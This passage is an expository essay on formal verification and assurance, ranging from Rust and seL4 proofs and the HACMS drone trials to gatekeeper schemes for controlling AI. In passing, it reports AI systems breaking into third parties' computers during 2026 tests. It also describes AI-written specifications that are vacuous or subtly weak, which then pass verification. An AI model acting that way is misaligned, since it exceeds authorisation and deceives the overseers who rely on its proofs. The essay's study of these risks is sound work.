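Some contestants proved more with other tools. For the library's linked list, a chain of records joined by pointers, they verified 19 functions for lists of any length. Their tool needed small changes to the source code. An additional check proved that the changed version can do everything the original can, so if the changed version is free of memory errors, the original must be too.

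None of this work found a previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues credit the library's existing tests and Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and reports forbidden operations, for this. Their explanation is reasonable for the verified functions, because Kani checked every input to almost 12,000 of them and found no memory error that the testers had missed.

Extending this result to the rest of the library would be a mistake, because the 11,970 functions are far from a random sample. About 85% of them are ordinary safe functions, and Autoharness mostly skipped *generic* functions, which work with many types of data, and functions that take pointers. If the sample were random, the 3/n rule would suggest that fewer than one in 4,000 of the other functions has such an error. The contest has covered strings and growable lists only partly, if at all, and nobody has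 solved either of its two challenges about code shared between threads. Over three years, developers have reported more than 74 faults that could let safe Rust code cause the errors Rust is meant to prevent.

Kani also doesn't check for simultaneous access by two threads or for violations of some of Rust's rules about pointers to the same memory. When a function fails only for certain inputs, the cause may be a real bug or an unwritten rule that callers must never supply those inputs. The organisers label such failures "needs contract" instead of counting them as bugs, so some of them could be real bugs.

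The contest did reveal some other mistakes, such as incorrect comments about when a function is safe to call. Some functions that shift several numbers at once also returned wrong results. The contestants found that fault through random testing because they had no formal model of the processor instructions involved.

A similar effort on CPython, which is written in C, went very differently. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate its functions into Lean line by line, test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. They have covered 16% of CPython so far and have 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

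CPython's developers test it heavily too, so testing alone can't explain the difference. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors before any test runs, and Kani mostly checked functions that make sense in isolation. CPython's bugs tend to come from odd interactions, such as an object changing a dictionary while Python is still searching it. The Rust result suggests that testing works well in a language that already excludes most memory errors. For C libraries, the hundreds of bugs that Claude found despite existing fuzz tests are a better guide.

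## From verified components to a whole system

Even if every program on a machine had its own proof, the machine as a whole would not automatically have one. Each proof relies on assumptions about the other parts, and someone has to show that those assumptions hold.

### When two parts rely on each other

Suppose two programs take turns sending each other a number. Their developers have proved, for each program, that it never sends a number above 100 unless it has already received one. Together, the two proofs guarantee that no number ever exceeds 100, although the reasoning may look circular. Whichever program goes first has received nothing, so its number is at most 100. The other program has then received only that number, so its reply is also at most 100, and the same reasoning applies to every later number.

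This is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Let P be what A guarantees and Q what B guarantees. The rule has two premises:

- If Q has held at every step before step n, then P holds at step n.
- If P has held at every step before step n, then Q holds at step n.

Therefore P and Q hold at every step. Otherwise there would be a first step at which one of them failed. Both would have held at every earlier step, so by the premises both would hold at that step too, which is a contradiction.

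The word "before" prevents the circularity. If two wires copy each other without any delay, each carries 0 whenever the other does, but both may still carry 1. One delay is enough to rule this out, so if A relies only on what B did earlier, B may also rely on what A does at the same step.

P and Q must also be safety properties, because only these have a first moment of failure. Suppose A eventually sends a message if B eventually sends one, and vice versa. Both statements hold even if each program waits forever for the other and neither sends anything.

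### Two secure machines that leak together

Noninterference is not a safety property, so this rule doesn't cover it. In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that two systems that each protect a secret can leak it when connected. He used a definition of noninterference for systems whose inputs don't fully determine their behavior. It requires that for any run and any change to the secret inputs, there is another possible run that has the changed inputs and looks the same to the public.

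In a version of his example, machines A and B send each other secret messages at arbitrary times, and secret users can also send messages to A. At some point A sends a public "stop" signal, which B receives. Each machine then outputs publicly whether the total number of secret messages it had sent and received by then was odd or even.

Each machine is secure by itself. An extra secret input would change A's total from even to odd, but A might also have sent one more message, which would make it even again. The public therefore learns nothing about the inputs from A's announcement, and the same is true of B. But when the machines are connected, every message between them counts once for A and once for B:

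| Messages from users | Messages between A and B | A announces | B announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | even (4) | even (4) |
| 1 | 4 | odd (5) | even (4) |
| 1 | 5 | even (6) | odd (5) |

If the two announcements differ, the secret users have sent an odd number of messages. A can no longer hide an input by sending another message, because that message changes B's total too. Connecting the machines has removed some of the possible runs that each machine's secrecy depended on.

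McCullough proposed a stronger property, *restrictiveness*, which systems keep when they are connected. Roughly, a secret input must not change what the public sees, even if a public input follows immediately. B fails this test because if "stop" arrives right after a secret message, B has no time to send another one. Anyone building a large system from secure parts therefore has to choose the definition of secrecy before verifying the parts.

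### Two proofs that claimed the same serial port

The xv6 kernel's proof also consists of many smaller ones. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, the theorem about each function takes the specifications of the functions it calls as premises. Short linking files, 3,288 lines in all, supply those premises. A final step combines the kernel's invariants into one statement about the machine when it is switched on, and this step exposed a bug.

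xv6 prints text through a serial port, which has a small queue for outgoing characters. One part of the kernel printed the output of user programs and another printed the kernel's own messages. Suppose the queue had room for one more character:

1. The first part, running on one core, checked the queue and found a free place.
2. The second part, running on another core, found the same free place.
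3. Both wrote a character, and the queue overflowed.

Both parts had correct proofs, but each proof assumed that its part owned the queue. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not give the queue to both, so they couldn't complete the combined proof until they made both parts use the same lock. The original design didn't require this, so that a student's broken kernel could print an error message even if a lock was stuck.

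This conflict showed up in the logic because both proofs used the same model of the port. If two teams had verified the parts separately, each with its own model, they might never have noticed it.

### The HACMS trials

The best-known test of a whole system built around verified parts is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Professional attackers had the source code and all the documentation, but no physical access to the vehicles. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

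| Target | Attackers' access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Remote, six weeks | They took control in flight and shut out the operator |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | Remote, six weeks | They did not get in |
| Both vehicles, now with seL4 | Also administrator rights in the Linux partition that ran the camera software | They destroyed the camera software but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight |
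| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | They compromised some subsystems, but the flight continued safely |

Researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the rebuilt quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the whole vehicle has no memory errors, discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and eventually delivers every valid message it receives to the motor controller. A radio jammer can still stop messages from reaching the vehicle.

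On the helicopter, Boeing's engineers kept much of the old software. As *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains, they first moved it into a virtual machine on seL4, then divided it among several, and finally rewrote the critical parts as small separate components. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux and could send data only to a component that checked it. The network code was ordinary C, but it handled only encrypted packets, so an attacker who took it over could not forge a command.

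This design reduced the number of parts that had to be correct, but the proofs did not cover all of them. The language used for much of the new code rules out memory errors but does not guarantee correct results. The proof about the program that sets up seL4's permissions covered a detailed model of that program, not its code. The argument from the separate theorems to the safety of the whole vehicle was informal.

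*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists a proof of functional correctness for the Arm version of seL4 that supports virtual machines, but not a proof of the isolation theorems. DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition is therefore too strong.

The first success is also weaker evidence for proofs than it seems, because the original quadcopter had no security and checking who sent each command would probably have stopped the first attack. The later tests are better evidence, because the attackers started with administrator rights inside the vehicle and still couldn't get from one partition to another, which is what seL4 is supposed to prevent. However, nobody ran the same test on the same design with an unverified kernel, so we don't know how much the proofs added. Air Force Magazine reports that DARPA later invited visitors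 at the DEF CON hacking conference to attack the quadcopter, and that nobody succeeded.

The approach suits systems whose parts and connections stay fixed and whose security depends on only a few small components. A helicopter's camera, for example, doesn't need to control its motors. An office computer is much harder to divide up, because a single mail program needs access to the network, the user's documents and files from strangers.

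### Proofs from the application to the processor

Logic can replace the informal step if the theorems about neighbouring layers fit together. For a program on a simple machine, three theorems are enough:

1. Everything the source program can do meets the specification.
2. Everything the compiled program can do, the source program can do.
3. Everything the processor's circuit can do when it runs the compiled program, the instruction set allows that program to do.

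Together the proofs imply that everything the circuit can do meets the specification. This conclusion no longer mentions the programming language or the instruction set, so nobody has to trust the formal descriptions of them. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, considers this a major advantage. Suppose someone swaps the names of two instructions in the formal instruction set. Either a proof will fail, or the compiler and the processor will both use the swapped names and the machine will still work.

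Researchers have built complete stacks of this kind for small machines. The Texas company Computational Logic published one in 1989, and in 2019 the CakeML project ran programs from its verified compiler on a verified processor. The xv6 proof covers much more software but does not include a verified processor. Readers can skip its 85,030 lines of function specifications, because these do not appear in the final theorem, but still have to trust the processor model.

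Joining layers also tests the specifications between them. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich tried to prove that `echo hello world` prints the right words, many of their system call specifications turned out to be too weak. They had to revise the specifications repeatedly, and each round took about an hour.

### The gap between seL4 and its programs

No one has yet connected seL4's proofs to the programs that run on it. This gap matters because, as *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* notes, seL4 leaves much to those programs, including complex parts of memory management.

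Many developers use the seL4 Microkit, which simplifies the kernel's interface. They list the programs, their memory and the channels between them in one file. A tool turns this file into a complete list of kernel objects and capabilities, and a set-up program creates them when the machine starts, as *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) explains. Verification of the set-up code is still under way. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports that a solver has verified part of the Microkit's own interface, but that proof assumes that seL4's system calls behave as the Microkit requires.

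This assumption is surprisingly hard to prove, as Sison explained in July 2026. seL4's correctness theorem describes what happens each time a program enters the kernel. But suppose program A asks for a message and none is waiting:

1. The kernel suspends A and runs program B.
2. B and other programs make kernel calls of their own, and devices send interrupts.
3. B sends A a signal, and the kernel later resumes A.

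A made only one call, but the kernel ran many times before that call returned. The prover has to show that nothing that ran in between interfered with A. Sison called this "an unsolved problem" for calls that wait on other processes. His group has proved parts of this, including that the kernel's code for receiving a message leaves most of the relevant state unchanged.

The xv6 theorem, published a few months later, does cover such calls, since the shell has to wait for `echo` to finish, but it doesn't guarantee that they return.

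### What usually stays outside

Even a proof that reached from the application to the circuit would normally say nothing about the people and companies around the machine:

| Left out of the proof | How it could defeat a verified helicopter |
|---|---|
| Configuration | An engineer gives the camera software access to the flight computer |
| Updates | A new version replaces the code that the proof covered |
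| Administrators | A mechanic installs malware |
| Stolen keys | A thief sends commands with valid credentials |
| Suppliers | The camera arrives with malware already on it |
| Physical access | Someone replaces a chip |

HACMS dealt with some of this in its final phase by adding a verified monitor that keeps the helicopter inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither a disloyal mechanic's malware nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave. The monitor would not stop a thief with the operator's key from flying it anywhere inside that area.

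### Fifty assumptions at 99%

Suppose that the argument for a whole system depends on 50 independent assumptions, each of which is 99% likely to hold. The probability that all of them hold is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

For the overall probability to reach 99%, each assumption would have to be about 99.98% likely. Removing half of the assumptions instead would raise the overall probability to 78%.

Real assumptions are not independent. Several may depend on the same processor model or the same engineer's understanding of a device, so one mistake can make them all false. The probability that all 50 hold would be 0.99 if they always failed together and 0.50 if no two ever did. A false assumption may also do no harm, as with the helicopter's network code, so 0.61 is not the probability that the system is secure.

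Attackers are a bigger problem for this calculation. Fisher and colleagues point out that safety engineers traditionally plan for random, independent failures, while security engineers face an informed adversary who can make a system fail. Rowhammer is one way to do this.

An attacker also needs only one false assumption and will look for the easiest one to exploit. In 2011 researchers found four ways to take over a car without touching it: through a repair shop's computer, the Bluetooth connection, the built-in phone link, and a song on a CD. Closing three of these would still have left the car open to attack. Marton Bognar and colleagues later found nine false assumptions in two small security architectures that had published proofs, and an attack for each.

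### Whether any guarantee is final

Böhme (2025) argues in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* that nobody can guarantee that a system has no security flaws. One reason is that defenders don't know every property that matters. Speculative execution, for example, looked harmless until researchers discovered Spectre. The other is that every proof is about a model, so an attacker can exploit whatever the model leaves out. He gives the example of a verified program running on AMD Zen 2 processors, which had a fault disclosed in 2023 that leaked data between programs.

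He therefore prefers to measure security by what an attack costs, and to improve defences after each successful attack. If a company offers a reward for a working attack and nobody claims it, he considers the cost of an attack to be at least as high as the reward.

Chlipala agrees that people always have to trust something, but argues that proofs can greatly shorten the list of things they must trust. Defenders don't have to name every attack in advance. A buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, can give an attacker so much control that the program would violate almost any theorem about its results. Proving that a route planner returns only places on the map therefore also rules out such overflows.

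Böhme's AMD example supports Chlipala. The fault left old data in part of a register that should have contained zeros, so the processor violated its instruction set. An attempt to extend the proof down to the circuit would have failed and exposed the fault. Spectre is a better example for Böhme, because the affected processors followed their instruction sets. Chlipala's answer is to include timing in the specification, which would expose Spectre, but the next attack may use power consumption or something else nobody thought to include.

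Böhme is right that no guarantee is final, but he goes too far when he calls reports of successful attacks the only reliable signal of a defence's strength. An unclaimed reward may just mean that nobody tried very hard, whereas a proof that no input causes a memory error does not depend on how hard anyone has looked for one. Chlipala's shorter list is an improvement, but he describes complete stacks, and nobody has verified a processor as complex as those in ordinary laptops. Owners of verified systems could use both ideas by publishing their remaining assumptions and paying anyone who can break one.

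## Assurance of powerful software systems, including AI

Someone has to weigh a system's proofs, tests and published assumptions together to decide whether a hospital or an airline should use it. Where failures can kill people, engineers often write this reasoning down as an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

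### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "this aircraft can stop on a wet runway". Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each, and explain why the evidence is good enough. They should also record their doubts, for instance that the test runway was smoother than most real ones, and say how they resolved each doubt or why they accept it.

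Britain made safety cases compulsory for North Sea oil platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. But writing a safety case does not make a system safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved.

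A theorem can be one piece of evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests judging it by whether the proof is sound, whether the tools are qualified for the job, and whether the verified model matches the real system. A theorem can meet all three criteria and still be irrelevant to the safety claim, as when a proof that the brake software never crashes is used to argue that the aircraft stops in time.

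### How certification uses proof

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. The vendor writes a *security target*, which lists the threats the product should withstand and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory then examines the product against it. Of the seven standard levels of scrutiny, only the highest, EAL7, requires a proof that a formal design meets a formal specification. Even at EAL7, the vendor may argue informally that the code follows the design, so seL4's proof about its C code goes further than EAL7 requires. EAL7 also requires evidence that seL4's theorems don't provide, such as the results of penetration tests and proof of secure delivery procedures.

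Buyers need to read a product's security target as well as its assurance level. Windows 2000 was certified at the fourth level in 2002, but against requirements meant for organisations whose users are not hostile.

Aircraft software has to satisfy a standard called DO-178C, whose requirements depend on how bad a failure would be, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (probably a crash). Developers must trace the code back to requirements and test it thoroughly. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests and reviews with proofs if they show that the method is sound and justify every assumption. They still have to run some tests on the actual computer. Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380.

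This approach fits neural networks poorly. A neural network computes its output using *weights*, numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

### A server that runs an AI model

Suppose several hospitals rent an AI model on one server to summarise patients' letters. Each hospital keeps its records in its own virtual machine, and all of them send requests to one *inference program*, the software that runs the model. The owner claims that no hospital can obtain another's records through this server. With the best methods available in 2026, the case might look like this:

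| Claim | Status | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machines never share memory | Proved | The processor may differ from its model |
| The access policy gives each hospital only its own files | Proved | A thief may log in with a stolen key |
| Outsiders can reach only the port for encrypted requests | Proved | Someone may change the rules after the analysis |
| The server started the versions that have these proofs | Tested at every start | An attacker may alter the software later |
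| The inference program never mixes up two hospitals' requests | Tested | A rare combination of requests may confuse it |
| Response times reveal nothing about other hospitals' requests | Assumed | They probably do reveal something |
| Administrators don't copy the records | Assumed | One of them might |

The claim about mixed-up requests is a good candidate for proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes Keystone, a new project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to verify inference software, which Donaldson says has an unusually clean specification. A language model produces text in small pieces called *tokens*, and each next token comes from a mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens. Real inference programs are more complicated because they process many users' requests together and reuse stored results when two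 requests begin with the same text. A proof that such a program always computes the function would show that it cannot mix up the hospitals' requests, because the function for one hospital's request doesn't take another hospital's text as an input.

Two gaps would remain. The first is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The specification therefore has to permit small differences, which can depend on what other requests the program is processing at the time. The second is that response times can reveal information. A hospital that gets an unusually fast answer may learn that another hospital recently sent a request with the same beginning. The owner could stop sharing stored results between hospitals, but some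 answers would then take longer.

### Proofs about the machine and about the model

Even an inference program with no bugs will produce a dangerous answer if the model's weights lead to one. Proving that the machine running a model is secure is therefore a separate problem from proving that the model's behaviour is harmless, and researchers have made much more progress on the first.

Isolation, permissions and network paths can be specified precisely, and proofs about them hold whatever the AI model does. Protection of the model's weights against theft can also be partly proved. If the weights take up one terabyte and a verified component lets at most 100 megabytes a day leave the server, sending out an uncompressed copy would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The proof does not cover physical theft of the disk.

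The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents may act in ways that people cannot fully monitor. Taylor (2026) reports in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that systems from several AI companies broke into third parties' computers during tests in 2026. But the agenda goes too far when it promises guarantees that AI systems themselves "behave exactly as intended", because nobody has written down exactly what a general-purpose model should do.

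In a June 2026 survey, Sarma, Irving and co-authors asked formal-methods experts whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", as Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes the question. The survey was limited to infrastructure, so even a confident yes would not mean that anyone can prove a model's answers harmless.

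### The proposal to make AI safe by proof

Some researchers want to prove facts about behaviour as well. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence is to build AI that provably meets requirements written by humans. Under their proposal, nobody would have to understand how the AI works. It could recommend an action and supply a proof that the action is safe, and people would only have to check the proof.

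Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divided the task into three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

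For example, suppose the level x of a reservoir must never exceed 100. Every hour, an AI chooses a change u between −5 and 5, and rain and leaks change the level by an unknown amount d between −2 and 2, so the next level is x + u + d. A small program, the *gatekeeper*, allows the AI's choice only if x + u + 2 ≤ 100, and otherwise sets u to −5.

If the level is at most 100 now, it will be at most 100 an hour later. After an allowed choice this follows from the gatekeeper's check, and after an order of −5 the level is at most 100 − 5 + 2 = 97. By induction the reservoir never overflows, however clever or malicious the AI is. (Simply switching the AI off would not be enough, because it would still rain.)

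If d can occasionally exceed 2, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. If the chance of this in any one hour is at most p, the chance of an overflow in ten years (about 87,600 hours) is at most 87,600p. This limit is 0.09% if p is one in a hundred million, but 8.8% if p is one in a million. Only weather records can help decide between these values of p.

### Modelling the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson compares guaranteed safe AI with the models structural engineers use to calculate the forces on a bridge. These models work well, but engineers treat the results as estimates and add a safety margin. Guaranteed safe AI is meant to give much stronger assurances, and Dickson doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough for that.

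*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a more sweeping objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor worry for a reservoir, since new physics is very unlikely to change how water behaves there. The model is more likely to fail because a sensor gets stuck.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs to include only the effects that matter to the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, it can allow for more possibilities than will really occur, as the reservoir model does for rain. This reply is much weaker for an AI that talks to people. If the model allows that a reader might do anything after reading any text, the gatekeeper can't prove any text safe and has to block everything. The gatekeeper can let useful answers through only if the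 model predicts what readers will do, and nobody knows how to predict that reliably.

In a comment on Dickson's article, Omohundro replied that people should design systems whose safety can be verified. He wants to use formal models to prove that adversaries in a specified class cannot violate stated criteria, for instance by extracting a cryptographic key. That is a good plan for keys and reservoirs, but it restricts what the AI may do, and a company with a less restricted product may win the customers.

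### Specifying harm

The reservoir's specification also has a gap, because an AI could satisfy the ban on overflow by draining the reservoir completely. Adding a lower limit would fix this, but someone has to notice the problem first.

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that most software has no precise specification because nobody could write a coherent one. Compilers and small kernels are exceptions because their specifications are mathematically clean, describe a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, and have broad agreement. Web browsers and word processors have no comparable specification. "Do no harm" is even harder to specify, since people disagree about what counts as harm.

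Some useful specifications don't have to settle this disagreement. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann mentions the possibility of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, so that harm the AI didn't cause, such as storm damage, doesn't count against it. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann treats these as social questions and wants the people affected to help answer them.

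### Verifying neural networks

Many neural networks consist of simple units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Here is a network with two such units:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

A verifier can prove that f(x) is never above 1 by checking each combination of units being on or off. If both are off, f(x) = 0. If only the first is on, f(x) = x, which is at most 1. If both are on, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The second can't be on alone, because x would have to be both above 1 and at most 0. These cases cover every x, but a network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations, so tools rule out large groups of them at once.

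Cofer (2023) describes a formal analysis of a small neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The researchers verified that the network always turns the aircraft away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it failed to turn the aircraft away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Both results are useful, but they concern a few numbers, such as distances and angles. Language models pose an additional problem because nobody has a formula for "harmful text".

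NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev that applies Gödel's reasoning to AI. Vassilev concludes that nobody can patch a language model once and expect it to stay safe, so defenders must keep searching for weaknesses until attacks require more resources than attackers have. Like Rice's theorem, this kind of argument is about systems in general. It doesn't affect the reservoir's gatekeeper, which never has to evaluate the AI.

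Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and this part of their plan has held up best. The proofs about xv6 and Signal have confirmed it for software, but they have not made it any easier to model the world or to define harm.

### The turn to cyber defence

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme to put the gatekeeper idea into practice, originally under Dalrymple. Its first plan, in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the programme, explained in May 2026 that it had changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification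 tools, and its first application is now cybersecurity.

Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. A proof can remove a whole class of bugs from a program, while patching removes them one at a time. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter promoting a £20 million ARIA call for proposals, compares the task with the worldwide effort to prepare computers for the year 2000.

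How much software this could cover is uncertain. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, from limited data, that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. Starting from seL4, with about 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of n lines would take

20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

without AI. The essay expected AI to make this 3 to 10 times faster within a few years. For xv6 the formula gives about 9 person-years, and the actual figure was a little over half a person-year, so the speed-up was already about 16-fold, although the two kernels' theorems differ. Even so, Linux, with 40 million lines, would take 20 million person-years.

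The square law need not hold for software that can be divided into parts. Verifying a million lines as one program would take 200,000 person-years, but verifying them as a hundred separate programs of 10,000 lines would take 2,000, plus the work of specifying and connecting the programs. New systems could be designed to be divided this way, although Linux was not.

Sceptics doubt that verification will cover the weaknesses that attackers actually exploit. Many banks and governments still depend on COBOL, a language from 1959 with many incompatible versions, and a formal description from the 1990s reportedly covered only 40% of it. Organisations may also ignore existing verified software. miTLS, a verified program for encrypted web connections, took ten years to develop but has seen little use. Attackers can also get in without exploiting a bug, for example by finding a password in an unprotected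 file.

The sceptics are right about old systems, at least for the next few years. They are less convincing about configurations, because companies already use solvers to check access policies and firewall rules. Omohundro concedes that the transition to provably safe systems will be hard and may lead to deaths. Defenders can still gain a lot by verifying a few widely used libraries, as long as they don't neglect passwords and updates.

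### Who checks specifications that AI writes

All of these plans depend on correct specifications, and AI increasingly writes those too. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) shows that "verified" can then mean very little. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 and the verification language Dafny to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results on a set of 164 small programming problems, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification.

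The other programs may still be correct. The method did not require postconditions, and a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate file. But a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" would probably assume that Dafny had proved the answers correct.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires each part of a program to have at least one postcondition that refers to the specification, but 11% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% on another. Specifications that are too weak can cause such failures, though there are other possible explanations. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A function that always returns 0 therefore passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

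Testing the specification with deliberately wrong answers would expose this, much as planted bugs tested the specifications for Signal. Another check is to prove that two independently written specifications are equivalent, as in the CLEVER benchmark. This works less well if copies of the same model wrote both, because both specifications may contain the same misinterpretation of the request.

In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) assigns specifications to humans, proofs to AI agents, and proof checking to Lean. The Signal project has already departed from this division, since AI models helped write its specifications and experts then reviewed them. That seems acceptable if the review is thorough, and a thorough review seems feasible. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read the 26,000 lines that readers of Signal's proof have to trust in 260 hours.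 Reading all 6.5 million lines of Lean would take 65,000 hours, but Lean checks most of those lines automatically.

However, reviewers can read a line without noticing what is missing from it. Ammann wants tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools will probably use AI too, and Ammann leaves open how far the approach still depends on AI systems being reliable and well-intentioned. A proof checker protects people from an AI's bad proofs, but not from an AI that writes a subtly weak specification and then helps review it.
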